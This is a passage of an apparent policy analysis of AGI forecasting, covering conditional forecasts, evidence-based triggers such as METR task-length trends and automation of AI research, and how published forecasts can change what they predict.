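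These groups disagree on three questions: whether current methods are enough, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve after reaching human level. Planners could use these questions as key uncertainties, because Sarma and colleagues describe evidence that would help answer each one. For the first, that evidence would be whether much larger training runs make AI better at unfamiliar problems or only at familiar tests.

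There is little reason to trust specific dates in AI forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI and found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to AI. When Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. Planners who need probabilities for AI scenarios should therefore ask several kinds of forecaster and look at where they differ.

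Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how different levels of investment or a diplomatic agreement would change when AGI arrives. The specialists Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2020 had already prioritized producing forecasts that could guide action.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as policy advice. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a frightening AI accident, and governments sign a treaty 60 percent of the time after an accident but only 5 percent of the time without one. The treaty halves the risk of a later catastrophe, from 10 to 5 percent after an accident and from 1 to 0.5 percent otherwise. An accurate forecaster would still give catastrophe a 3.9 percent chance if there is a treaty and 1.9 percent if there is not, because most treaties follow accidents. A minister might then reject a treaty that would reduce the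 risk. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the risk with and without a treaty in otherwise identical circumstances. The conditional trees do not settle whether a policy would reduce risk, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in them to be causal.

Sarma and colleagues tie the timing of policy responses to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in the laboratory, because a system that helps to design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Job programmes can wait for changes in employment and wages, but governments need to build the administrative systems for them earlier. Support for research and training should continue regardless of forecasts.

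They also set out the dispute over how much to spend preparing for the chance that AGI comes soon. Evaluation teams and technical staff are useful even if AGI arrives late, and a government that is unprepared for an early arrival could face a disaster. But badly designed rules favour large companies and discourage useful research, and these harms are easy to overlook. The threat of catastrophe can also be used to justify almost any expense. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are valuable in every scenario, which is the usual argument for a robust strategy.

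### Two triggers, and how near they were in December 2026

The report gives two examples of events that should make planners revise any scenario in which AGI is far off. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

By December 2026, the first trigger was close. METR's measurements had reached 12 hours in February and were doubling about every three months. If that pace continued, AI would have reached two working weeks, or 80 hours, in the autumn and about 110 hours by early December. This extrapolation refers to tasks that AI completes only half the time. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggested that AI handled much shorter tasks in everyday work. Whether AI had met the condition depends on how reliable it has to be, which the report does not specify.

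The second trigger depends even more on how it is measured. AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, so by that measure they had passed half, but people were still involved in most code changes at Google DeepMind and still directed the research at Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation does not always mean faster progress, since companies may need it just to keep their current pace. Even so, both triggers were near enough that an agency using them should already have been reviewing its slower scenarios.

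A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and wants it in force before AI can complete a year-long project, or about 2,000 hours of work. If task lengths double every three months, they grow 256-fold in two years, so the government has to start when AI can manage tasks of about eight hours. If they double every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, it can wait until AI can manage tasks of about 185 hours. A trigger set at tasks that take several weeks would therefore leave enough time only at the slower pace.

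Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A fixed threshold may also measure the wrong thing. But an agency that promises only to reassess can keep reassessing indefinitely without acting. The agency could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who will conduct the review, how soon it must finish and which decisions it must cover.

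### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a regular rate. The industry then built its technology plans around the trend, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their rivals to do so. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

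AI forecasts could work the same way. A prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talented staff, which may bring AGI nearer. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most heavily are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent evidence that the predictions are right. Forecasters and AI researchers also share many social circles, which makes it easier for them to make the same mistake.

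A forecast can also prevent what it describes. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow development, superintelligence would arrive later than in the story, and the forecast would look wrong even though it had been useful.

Critics can argue that publishing such forecasts encourages a race. A widely read prediction that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage might persuade real leaders to take the risks that some participants took in RAND's exercise about a Chinese AGI programme. But shared expectations can also help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation in time. Keeping forecasts secret would do little to restrain AI companies, which make their own, and would leave the public and most governments less informed and less able to spot mistakes.

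The second case is stronger for forecasts that include their reasoning, although nobody has measured how much any AI forecast has sped up or slowed development.

Forecasters could try to allow for the public's reaction to a forecast, but this creates a conflict between accuracy and usefulness. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 40 percent if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the risk by 0.6 points. A forecast of 40 percent reduces the risk to 16 percent, so the forecast is too high. A forecast of 25 percent reduces the risk to exactly 25 percent, so it is accurate but leaves the risk nine points higher than the first forecast would. A forecaster can avoid this choice by publishing 40 percent as the risk if nobody takes precautions.
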